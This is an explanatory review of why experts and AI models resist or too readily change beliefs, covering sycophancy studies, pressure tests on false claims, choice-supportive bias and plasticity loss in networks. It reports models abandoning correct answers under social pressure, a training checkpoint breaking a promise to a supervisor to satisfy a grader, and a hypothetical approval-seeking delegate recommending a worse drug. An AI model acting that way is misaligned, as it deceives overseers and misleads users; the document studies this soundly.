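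How much a model yields depends on how the user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven recent models judge 240 short moral stories, then replayed each conversation with and without a single line of pushback. GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the confident opinion and 21.7 for the mild question. Neither kind of pushback moved Claude Opus 5. Most of the models ran with little or no reasoning, so these figures may not hold for models that reason at greater length.

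Some of this yielding could be reasonable, because an objection is weak evidence. Suppose people object four times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. After an objection, an adviser who was 99 per cent sure should still be 96 per cent sure, while one who was 50 per cent sure should drop to 20 per cent and change the answer. Huang and Zhang's models did move much more on stories where their first answers had varied. But Claude Sonnet 5's reversals also rose by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 of its first answers had agreed. In one of these stories, it had judged every time that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then called the act wrong after one line of contrary opinion.

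### Talking models out of arithmetic

Sokol and colleagues wanted to know whether any of a model's beliefs are safe from this. They define core beliefs as commitments that organise many others, which people tend to protect even when they can't answer an argument against them. They tried to get models to accept five false statements:

- The Earth is flat.
- The Apollo Moon landing was fake.
- Barcelona is the capital of Spain.
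- Evolution is false.
- 2 + 2 = 5.

They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They pressed the models with appeals to trust, general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and criticism of the model's concessions and way of arguing, but offered no specific evidence against the true claims. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

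Appeals to the relationship between user and model were enough to make every model in the first group give way on every statement, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models resisted those appeals. They pointed out the contradictions the user was trying to create and held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They eventually gave way to doubts about their knowledge. They first conceded that they could not independently verify what they had learned, then applied that concession to the claim itself. At that point, no model kept the belief while admitting that it could not answer the argument.

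Sokol and colleagues conclude only that models did not always protect these five beliefs under these conditions, not that models have no core beliefs. They tested no people, so they cannot say whether humans would do better. A model may also have been playing along without saying so. The paper doesn't report how often models gave way, because it counted a model as failing if it gave way in even one of five runs. If a model had an independent 1 per cent chance of yielding at each of 20 turns, five conversations would produce at least one failure about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers also kept pressing resistant models with new kinds of argument until one worked. The study is good evidence that a determined person could get these models to give way without offering them evidence, but poor evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

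### Yielding without listening

None of this makes a model open-minded. A model that abandons arithmetic to preserve a friendship is responding to social pressure rather than to a fact about numbers, and it might still ignore facts it is given, as Zhang and Li's biology agents often did.

Huang and Zhang found both kinds of response in a second set of questions, which asked models to follow a simple calculation over many rounds. When a user challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6, it often redid the calculation, and most of the replies that showed this work ended with the correct answer. It therefore gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. When the user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its own in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no new working, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting only reversals would hide this difference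 between the models.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how four small open models responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with relevant evidence, presented either on its own or as the user's claim. The table shows percentages averaged over four sets of questions.

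| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it when the user made the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The contrast was sharpest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where Llama-3.1-8B gave up 43.7 per cent of its right answers under pressure but corrected only 15.6 per cent of its wrong ones after reading a note. The comparison is a little unfair, because the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder for it, and the notes, taken from Wikipedia, may not always have settled the question. Still, a model clearly can give in to pressure often and yet correct few of its errors when given evidence. Evidence was also less effective when it came from the user, which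 is odd if these models are simply inclined to agree with users. They may treat a reference note as a more reliable source.

Training models to resist pressure can also make them less likely to correct their errors. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, its rate of yielding fell by 32.9 points, and its rate of correcting errors after a note fell by 53.7 points. They found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same components. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly reports that models that more often adopted a user's claims also updated more on useful information in their context, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models.

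The trade-off isn't inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same anti-pressure training made Llama-3.1-8B both firmer and better at using evidence, and training on both goals together helped on three of the four sets of questions. But a developer who reports only that a new delegate is less sycophantic has not shown that it still responds to evidence.

### Pleasing the grader

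A model can learn to please its grader as well as the person in the conversation. Reward-seeking is the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text implied that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

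Such behaviour is usually hard to detect, because a model trying to help and one trying to get a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They took four successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

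The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in the run broke it 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early copy broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time. The late copy was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned what the grader rewarded, so most of the difference came from the sharp fall when it thought the grader valued honesty.

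Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership or an invented European law. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less. If later models had merely become better at absorbing the documents, those choices should have shifted too.

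These results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the models had not been through the safety training that normally comes before release. They show that this kind of training can strengthen a model's attachment to its grader, but not how strong that attachment is in the models people use. Models can evidently learn to put different authorities first. The researchers also trained versions of another model to please the grader, users or leadership, and their method mostly identified which one each version had been trained to please.

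### When the approver will not move

After the trial of the older blood-pressure drug, the senior doctor was still 95 per cent sure that it was better, while the graduate put the chance at 17 per cent. Suppose a persistent AI delegate reads the trial as the graduate did, but the senior doctor must approve its recommendations. If training has taught the delegate to seek approval, it will recommend the older drug. After a second trial of the same strength, the delegate would be 96 per cent confident in the newer drug, but the doctor would still favour the older one by about four to one. Until a third such trial changed the doctor's mind, the delegate would keep recommending a drug it had good reason to think was worse.

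The delegate's rigidity in this example comes entirely from the doctor, and it would last longer if the doctor were biased as well as confident. If the operator has trained the delegate on years of the doctor's decisions, its weights may preserve the doctor's preferences after the doctor retires, until someone retrains it on different ones. No delegate in these experiments worked under one approver for years, so the size of the effect is unknown.

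The approver may also have a reputation at stake. A minister who appointed the delegate and has defended its decisions is in the position of Prendergast and Stole's experienced manager, because each reversal suggests that the earlier decisions, and perhaps the appointment, were mistakes. Li's remedy of asking only for a final report isn't available, because a delegate that decides every week never makes one. A new government would have no stake in the old record, and might change more than the evidence justified to look decisive.

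A developer can explain a change of mind more easily than a minister or an ageing professor can, because it can blame the previous version for past errors and present the change as an upgrade. That works less well if the developer has been marketing the AI delegate on its long record of sound decisions, which a reversal would call into question.

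## Identity and loyalty to one's own past answers

Identity-based resistance means rejecting evidence because accepting it would threaten who one is or the group one belongs to. A senior doctor who has championed an old treatment for thirty years, or who belongs to a group of doctors who define themselves by it, may go on believing in it even when their reputation is not at stake, because giving it up can feel like becoming somebody else. Unlike concern for reputation, this resistance stops the private belief from changing, so it is belief rigidity in the full sense.

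### Guns and skin cream

The best-known evidence about group identity comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, who uses the term identity-protective cognition for people's tendency to reason their way to their group's view. Kahan argues that one person's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on gun policy, but an opinion that offends their friends can harm them a good deal. It can therefore be in people's interest to reason this way.

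In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The right method is to compare rates, although the large number of users who improved can mislead people: 75 per cent improved with the cream and 84 per cent without it. Another version used the same numbers for crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People with better numerical skills did better on the skin cream version, whatever their politics. On the handgun version, those skills helped mainly when the right answer fit their politics, so the answers of liberals and conservatives differed most among the most numerate.

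The link with numerical skill has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand did not find it in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Political groups differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, and most experiments can't separate the two. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may reasonably double-check a table that suggests otherwise, just as a biologist might double-check a file that lists PAX7 as a blood vessel marker.

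*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that warning people about ChatGPT's possible political bias made them less open to persuasion when they argued with it. The same difficulty arises here, because they may have been defending their party against an opponent or giving less weight to a source they had reason to distrust. Politics clearly affects how people read evidence, but researchers still dispute how much of this comes from protecting an identity.

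### Arguing oneself into a belief

Defending a theory in dozens of lectures might make an expert believe it more firmly. Cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger described in 1957, would explain why. It is the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict, and they can relieve it by changing the belief.

Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959 with a method now called induced compliance. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks and then, for either $1 or $20, told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 was reason enough to lie, while students who had lied for $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad. In later versions, people wrote essays against their own views, and some believed they could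 refuse. The theory predicts that views shift more when people feel they had a choice, because nobody else is then responsible for what they wrote.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they have done, an explanation that does not rely on discomfort. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, researchers came to accept that Bem's account better explains cases where attitudes are vague, while Festinger's, which does rely on discomfort, better explains clear contradictions between belief and action.

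A large replication cast more doubt on the effect. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), David Vaidis and colleagues ran the essay experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. People who wrote against their own view shifted their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. But the shift did not differ significantly between people who had a choice about writing against their view and people who had none, and this is the comparison that most clearly involves a person's sense of responsibility.

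### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the essay experiment on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should disregard the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. They asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In the main study of 900 runs, half the prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. The other half told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

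Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated Putin more highly after writing an essay praising him and less highly after writing one criticising him. The gap in ratings was larger when the model had a nominal choice of which essay to write (Cohen's d of 4.18, compared with 3.23 without a choice). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group.

Both figures are enormous by the standards of human psychology, but the comparison is misleading. Repeated runs of one model vary far less than a sample of people does, a problem Bose calls population collapse, and a small spread makes d large. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that the model rated Putin's overall leadership about 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one. In raw points, having a choice widened the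 gap in ratings between the two essays by about a third.

Lehr and colleagues considered a rival explanation, which they call a context window effect: a page of praise for Putin in the model's context makes further praise more likely, even without a drive towards consistency. They accept that this may account for part of the result, since GPT-4o's ratings shifted a good deal even when it had no choice. But they argue that it can't explain why the shift was larger when the model had a choice. Differences in essay quality don't seem to explain this either, because the effect of choice remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays.

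Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject this reading. They repeated the simpler first study in three ways, and in some runs the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position whoever had written it. That is hard to explain if the model was reconciling its opinions with its own conduct. However, Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between giving the model a choice and giving it orders, which is the basis for the stronger claim. Lehr and colleagues write in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate the critique.

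The effect of choice is real for GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence of anything like a self. The two prompts were worded differently, and small changes in wording can shift a model's answers for no obvious reason. The human result that GPT-4o seemed to reproduce is also the one that failed to replicate in the 39 laboratories, so the model may have behaved the way textbooks say people do. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect (a preference that depends on whether a prompt describes the same outcomes as gains or losses) until the prompt named the experiment. The effect was then larger than in humans. Lehr and colleagues did not name their experiment in the prompt, but they used the standard instructions from human studies.

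The effect matters to operators whatever its cause. If a health service asks an AI system to draft the case for an older blood-pressure drug and then, in the same session, to judge whether to keep paying for it, the draft may bias the judgement. Telling GPT-4o to ignore what it had written did not prevent the effect, so the health service would do better to use a separate session for the decision.

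### Hiding the first answer

An essay contains arguments, so it could influence a reader who had no loyalty to its author. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using answers without arguments. Their main tests asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After its first answer, the model received a second prompt with advice attributed to another model. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no opinion, and could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. Half of the second prompts showed the model its first answer, and the other half replaced that answer with "xx".

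Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5 per cent when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, it changed a visible answer 39.2 per cent of the time and a hidden one 85.0 per cent of the time. It never changed a visible answer otherwise. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it gave Gemma no information beyond what it could work out again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, and also found it in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

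Three further experiments help to identify the cause:

- In a task where the model had to pick the even number from two, the researchers replaced its right answer with the wrong one. It then changed the visible answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was not simply copying.
- When the cities were fictitious and the prompt supplied all their latitudes, the bias was about as large as before. It therefore does not arise because a visible answer outweighs knowledge held in the weights.
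- When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

In the last result, Gemma gave weight to its own earlier answer and ignored an independent answer from an equally able model. A good reasoner would do the opposite, because its own earlier answer adds nothing to what it already knows, while the independent answer is evidence. This finding need not contradict Cummins and colleagues, since an essay can sway a model whoever wrote it, and labelling an answer as the model's own can have an additional effect.

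Researchers can't run this experiment on people, because they would have to ask someone for an answer and their confidence in it, make them forget both, and ask again. With a model, they can leave the first answer out of the second prompt. The model's initial confidence never appears in the text, because researchers measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to the two options. Studies of people have to compare those who committed to an answer with those who didn't, as Falk and Zimmermann did with written estimates, and researchers can't know how confident the second group would have been at the start.

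### Too easily moved by disagreement

The same experiment revealed an error in the other direction. On a question with two options, Bayes' rule gives the confidence a model should have in its first answer after an adviser disagrees:

P(right | disagreement) = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

Here c is the model's starting confidence and a is the adviser's accuracy. If a model is 80 per cent sure and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63 per cent and it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule allows. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37 per cent and it would switch. When the advice agreed with the model, its confidence changed only 1.1 times as much as it should have.

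According to the formula, a model should switch answers only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so it should never change the model's answer. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched half the time even when its confidence was 77 per cent. With advisers of 60 and 70 per cent accuracy, it switched half the time at 92 and 96 per cent confidence, respectively.

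These results seem to conflict with the near-universal confirmation bias that Sadhu and colleagues reported, but the findings may be compatible because Sadhu and colleagues questioned models in a running conversation that contained their earlier answers. When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it was also reluctant to change it, but its confidence was so close to the maximum that Kumaran and colleagues couldn't test whether it gave extra weight to advice that agreed with that answer. The evidence also differed, since Kumaran and colleagues gave models an adviser's verdict, which they didn't have to work out, while Sadhu and colleagues' models had to apply a rule to each new fact.

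The two errors partly cancel out, which complicates the remedy of hiding a model's past answers. The table shows how far, on average, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.210 | +0.001 |
| Agreed | +0.090 | +0.051 |
| Disagreed | +0.086 | −0.300 |

Without advice, hiding the earlier answer almost eliminated the overconfidence. But when the adviser disagreed, hiding the answer replaced slight overconfidence with severe underconfidence. A health service that hid its delegate's earlier recommendation and then told the delegate that a rival agency disagreed might therefore get worse decisions than if it had left the recommendation visible. It would probably do better to hide the agency's verdict too and show the delegate only the trial data, though Kumaran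 and colleagues did not test this kind of advice.

### The word "your"

Kumaran and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and loyalty to past answers appears weaker in newer models. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models for their views on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not favoured, and attributed that position to the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often three older models came to prefer that position.

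| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The five newer models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, adopted a false "previous answer" only 12 to 42 per cent of the time. All five still gave it more weight than another AI's answer, but in GPT-5.4 the difference was only 5 percentage points. In a smaller test, taking "your" out of the sentence about the previous answer cut GPT-4o's adoption rate from 80.6 to 13.3 per cent. GPT-4o also wrote the Putin essays, so the results from those essays may be weak evidence about its successors.

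After the models had adopted planted positions, Wang and Koch argued for each model's original view. Seven of the eight models kept between 26 and 47 per cent of the positions they had adopted, which Wang and Koch compare to human commitment. But the prompt repeated the planted position alongside the counter-argument, which may have made the models more likely to keep it. Among models with enough cases to compare, attributing a position to the model itself made no clear difference to whether the model kept it.

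"Loyalty" may also be too simple a word for what happens inside the network. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) fixed a model's yes-or-no answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the effect on a different question about the same thing. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely for about four-fifths of the question pairs. Sometimes that is reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one version of Qwen3-4B, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for 12 per cent of pairs when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) set up a survey, and for 81 per cent when it set up an ordinary assistant. The same questions and first answers thus had largely opposite effects under the two prompts, which a fixed drive for self-consistency would not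 produce.

In each of the 22 open models, Armstrong could remove at least 83 per cent of the effect by cancelling one pattern of activity. This sometimes changed the model's answers to questions asked on their own, so it is not yet a remedy without side effects. Armstrong inserted all the first answers, and a model's own answers, with reasoning attached, might have a stronger effect.

### What starting afresh gives up

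A human expert can't simply decide to set aside thirty years of published opinions. An institution can bring in a new reviewer, but that reviewer will have different knowledge and usually less experience. The operator of an AI system can give the same evidence to a fresh copy with the same training but no access to the earlier recommendation. If the two copies disagree, the operator learns that the earlier recommendation, or something else in the first copy's context, affects the result. The fresh copy keeps everything in the weights, including any mistakes, such as the kind of answers that Zhang and Li's biology agents repeated even when the data contradicted them.

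Past answers can be useful, however. If a delegate spent a week comparing trials before it recommended a drug, its recommendation sums up work that may no longer be in its context. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) blocked the last part of a model's input from drawing directly on its earlier answer. In a task about tracking changing events, this reduced accuracy by 9.0 percentage points where the answer should have stayed the same and by 16.4 where it should have changed. The researchers caution that differences between the runs limit what these comparisons show about causes.

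Hiding a model's past answers also does little to stop it abandoning good ones. In Park and colleagues' simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. It first chose a candidate who had both. The researchers then withdrew the priority, which left the right answer unchanged, yet the ten models gave that answer only 46.7 per cent of the time on average. When the right answer did change, the models were correct in 93.1 per cent of cases. Blocking the earlier answer made almost no difference to the 46.7 per cent figure. The models seem to have dropped the conclusion because they lost one reason for it, even though the remaining reason still supported it. Someone who didn't check the remaining evidence could mistake this error for open-mindedness.

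### A trained character and a public record

Starting a new session clears only the context. It would not help if a delegate's resistance came from its character, the settled values and manner that a developer trains into the weights, because those are present in every session.

Most experiments on AI identity tell the model who it is in a prompt, so they test a less permanent kind of identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave models true or false information about which AI they were. When GPT-4o was told it was another company's model, it tended to favour that model, and instructions to stay neutral made little difference. In an experiment described in *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a prompt assigned models an identity before they rated various possible identities for an AI. Even when the assigned identity contradicted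 itself, they gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups. This apparent attachment resembles o4-mini's loyalty to a failing division when a prompt cast it as a long-serving executive. An operator could redirect such attachment by editing a sentence in the prompt, whereas nobody can reassign a human expert's identity overnight.

There is some evidence that models resist changing their views in ways that starting a new conversation would not remove. Wang and Koch obtained each model's original moral view in separate runs, so it came from the weights. They then reminded the model of that view and argued for another. The newer models moved readily towards nearby positions but very rarely adopted distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the other position in 157 trials where it was at least four points away on the seven-point scale. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so this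 could be sound judgement or rigidity. The pattern mostly disappeared in a small test with factual questions. A delegate that judges whether a drug works might therefore be less affected by its character than one that decides which patients should get the drug first.

If past answers are public, the operator may be unable to keep them from the delegate, because patients and lawyers will quote them and a web search may find them. A health service also has good reason to want some consistency, since two people with the same condition should normally get the same treatment. A fresh copy could judge the evidence without the record, and a separate session could then compare its conclusion with earlier decisions and explain any change. The prompt for that session could call these the service's decisions instead of "your" decisions, which would have mattered greatly for GPT-4o and might matter less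 for newer models.

Retraining could make the record much harder to hide. If a developer trains a new version on text that includes the delegate's published decisions and years of commentary on them, the old positions enter the weights, and a fresh copy will start with them. None of these experiments followed a model through that process. To keep a fresh start available, an operator would have to keep the delegate's decisions out of the training data, which would become harder as more people wrote about them.

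## Cognitive ageing and loss of plasticity in neural networks

An older expert with no investment, reputation or identity at stake may still struggle with a new theory, because older brains learn unfamiliar material less easily. Ageing involves both physical decay and decades of accumulated experience. Of the five proposed causes of rigidity, this seems the one AI systems most obviously lack, because they have no cells to age, but they can have plenty of experience. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the difficulty comes from physical decay and how much from prior learning.

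### What declines and what lasts

Psychologists often distinguish between fluid and crystallised abilities. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* defines fluid abilities as those that rely on mental processing, such as speed, memory and abstract reasoning. Crystallised abilities consist of acquired knowledge, including vocabulary and the specialised skills of a profession.

Processing speed falls at a nearly constant rate from early adulthood, according to *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*. Reasoning, memory for events and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) decline at an accelerating rate. Vocabulary keeps growing until people are in their sixties.

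Many of these findings come from comparing people of different ages at the same time, which mixes the effects of ageing with differences between generations. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* cites two studies that followed the same people for years. They found that vocabulary and other verbal skills began to fall at about 60 and fell faster after 74, though less than memory for events did. *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* points out that such studies have their own problems, because participants improve with practice at the tests and some drop out.

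A 65-year-old expert therefore usually knows more than a 30-year-old one but takes longer to learn something unfamiliar. This doesn't show that the older expert changes a belief less than the evidence warrants. The closest evidence for that is in a review, *Prediction in the Aging Brain*, which reports that older adults have trouble unlearning recently learned associations that are no longer relevant. Slower processing and weaker working memory don't fully explain this.

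*Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference* reports a different problem. Participants had to work out which "season" a game was in, and the season sometimes switched. Older people were more accurate than younger ones in the first six trials after a switch, but less accurate in the next six. The researchers suggest that the older people never settled firmly on one season, so they noticed switches more easily but chose less consistently afterwards.

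In another task, people moved a bucket to catch objects dropped from a hidden helicopter. A good learner moves the bucket a long way when unsure where the helicopter is, and hardly at all when sure. *Age differences in learning emerge from an insufficient representation of uncertainty* compared 57 older and 57 younger adults and found that the older adults took less account of their own uncertainty. After moderately large errors, their learning depended more on how surprising the result was. Similarly, *Neural correlates of reduced sensitivity to information about uncertainty during valuation* found that older adults changed how much they valued a gamble even when new information could not clarify its chance of winning.

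In these experiments, older people were worse at judging how much each piece of evidence should count, and they sometimes changed their beliefs too much as well as too little. But the experiments didn't test beliefs that people had held for decades, so the results are weak evidence of how an ageing chemist would treat a rival theory.

### Slower because there is more to search

Some of older people's slowness on certain tests may come from knowing more rather than from decline. The linguist Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued this in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* (2014), using simulated learners that read more and more text over a lifetime. As their vocabularies grew, the learners took longer to recognise words, although their learning mechanism had not deteriorated.

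The same idea could explain why older people find it hard to memorise unrelated pairs of words. Someone who has read for fifty years has much more evidence than a twenty-year-old that "necktie" does not predict "cracker", so a link between the two is harder to learn. On this account, older people score lower on tests that use arbitrary pairs because they have learned more about how words are used.

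*Age-Related Increases in Verbal Knowledge Are Not Associated With Word Finding Problems* found that, in a large sample of healthy adults, those with more verbal knowledge less often had a name stuck on the tip of the tongue, even after the researchers adjusted for education and fluid intelligence. This is evidence against the idea that knowing more words makes them harder to find. But an earlier study had linked larger vocabularies to more of these failures, so the question is still open.

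*Naming speed during language production in younger and older adults* lists rival explanations: general slowing, difficulty suppressing irrelevant information, and weaker connections within the brain's language system. The evidence counts against Ramscar's account as an explanation of word-finding problems, but none of it tests the claim about learning new pairs, which is more relevant to changing one's mind.

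### A young brain with old memories

A thought experiment separates the two possible causes. Suppose medicine could restore a 70-year-old chemist's brain to its condition at 25 without erasing any memories. The chemist then studies a language unlike any they know and a new theory that contradicts what they have taught for forty years.

If physical decay was the whole problem, the chemist will now learn both the language and the theory as easily as a clever 25-year-old. If only the theory remains difficult, the obstacle is what the chemist already believes about chemistry, which may just be a strong prior in a healthy mind. If both remain difficult, long experience has itself made the brain worse at learning in general.

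Someone who lived for centuries with a youthful body might or might not keep a youthful mind, and which of these would happen matters to debates about life extension. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) asked on his blog whether the minds of immortal humans would grow old and whether an artificial intelligence would. The question came up again in a comment thread, *Can you think of exceptions?*, where both sides answered it.

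One commenter attributed the brain's decline to cell ageing. Muscle and liver cells also decline, though their tasks never change, so it would be odd if the brain alone declined for some other reason. People also get better at most things for decades while learning one subject after another, which is hard to explain if learning reduces the ability to learn. On this view, the restored chemist would have no trouble with the language.

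Someone in the thread replied that it was "far from obvious" that all human degradation comes from ageing cells, and predicted that minds would also deteriorate as they adapted, as complex software does. One participant argued that biology does not easily explain the loss of flexibility in scientists who never abandon an outdated theory, and put the average loss of fluid intelligence at only five IQ points a decade. The other side answered that five points is a lot when top scientists are only 10 or 15 points ahead of ordinary ones, and that incentives would account for the rest. Neither side gave a source for its figures. Planck's stubborn old scientists are also weak evidence for a loss of flexibility with age, because age had little to do with how readily scientists accepted Darwin's theory.

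### Hanson's argument from software

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, has argued for years that complex systems of every kind become less flexible with experience. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he hypothesises that systems that adapt to one context "tend to get more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts". He sees this pattern in software, product designs, species, cells and brains.

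Hanson explains why systems become rigid by distinguishing their content from their architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. In a hospital's records system, a new patient is content, while the assumption that every patient has exactly one doctor is architecture. As a system gains content, more of it depends on the architecture, so the architecture becomes harder to change, until starting again takes less work than changing it.

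Hanson extends the argument to minds without biology. His "ems" are hypothetical computer emulations of particular human brains, running on replaceable hardware. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. After about a century of experience, which would take five weeks at that speed, its mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers and it would have to retire. Nobody has built an em, so this is a prediction from the analogy with software. Hanson was still arguing that large programs inevitably rot in the interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025).

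Lemire disputes the software half of the analogy. Linux began as a tool for running Unix on 386 PCs and now runs much of the internet. Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. Programmers still use parts of Java that date from 1998, and he thinks updates have made them more flexible too. Hanson replies that such systems last because their core architecture suited a stable problem and never had to change.

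This reply makes the hypothesis hard to test because it explains either outcome, whether an old program adapts or its company abandons it, by how well the architecture suited the task. Another commenter in the thread noted that a program can fail in a new setting because it has lost flexibility or because it never had enough, and that the two can look alike from outside. Distinguishing them requires measuring how well the same system adapts when it is young and again when it is old, which researchers can do with neural networks.

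### Networks that stop learning

Weights do not decay when left alone, so only further training can make a network worse at learning. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which new training erases what the network learned earlier.

Psychologists saw signs of this in small networks in the early 2000s. The best-known modern demonstration is *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which circulated as a preprint in 2023 before *Nature* published a version in 2024. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on 2,000 small tasks in sequence. In each task, the network learned to tell a new pair of object types apart, using 600 training pictures of each type.

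The network reached 89 per cent accuracy on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th. This is about the accuracy of a linear network, a far simpler model that lacks the features that make deep learning powerful. The tasks came in random order, so the later ones were no harder on average. Accuracy also declined across many other network designs and training settings, though the settings affected when the decline began.

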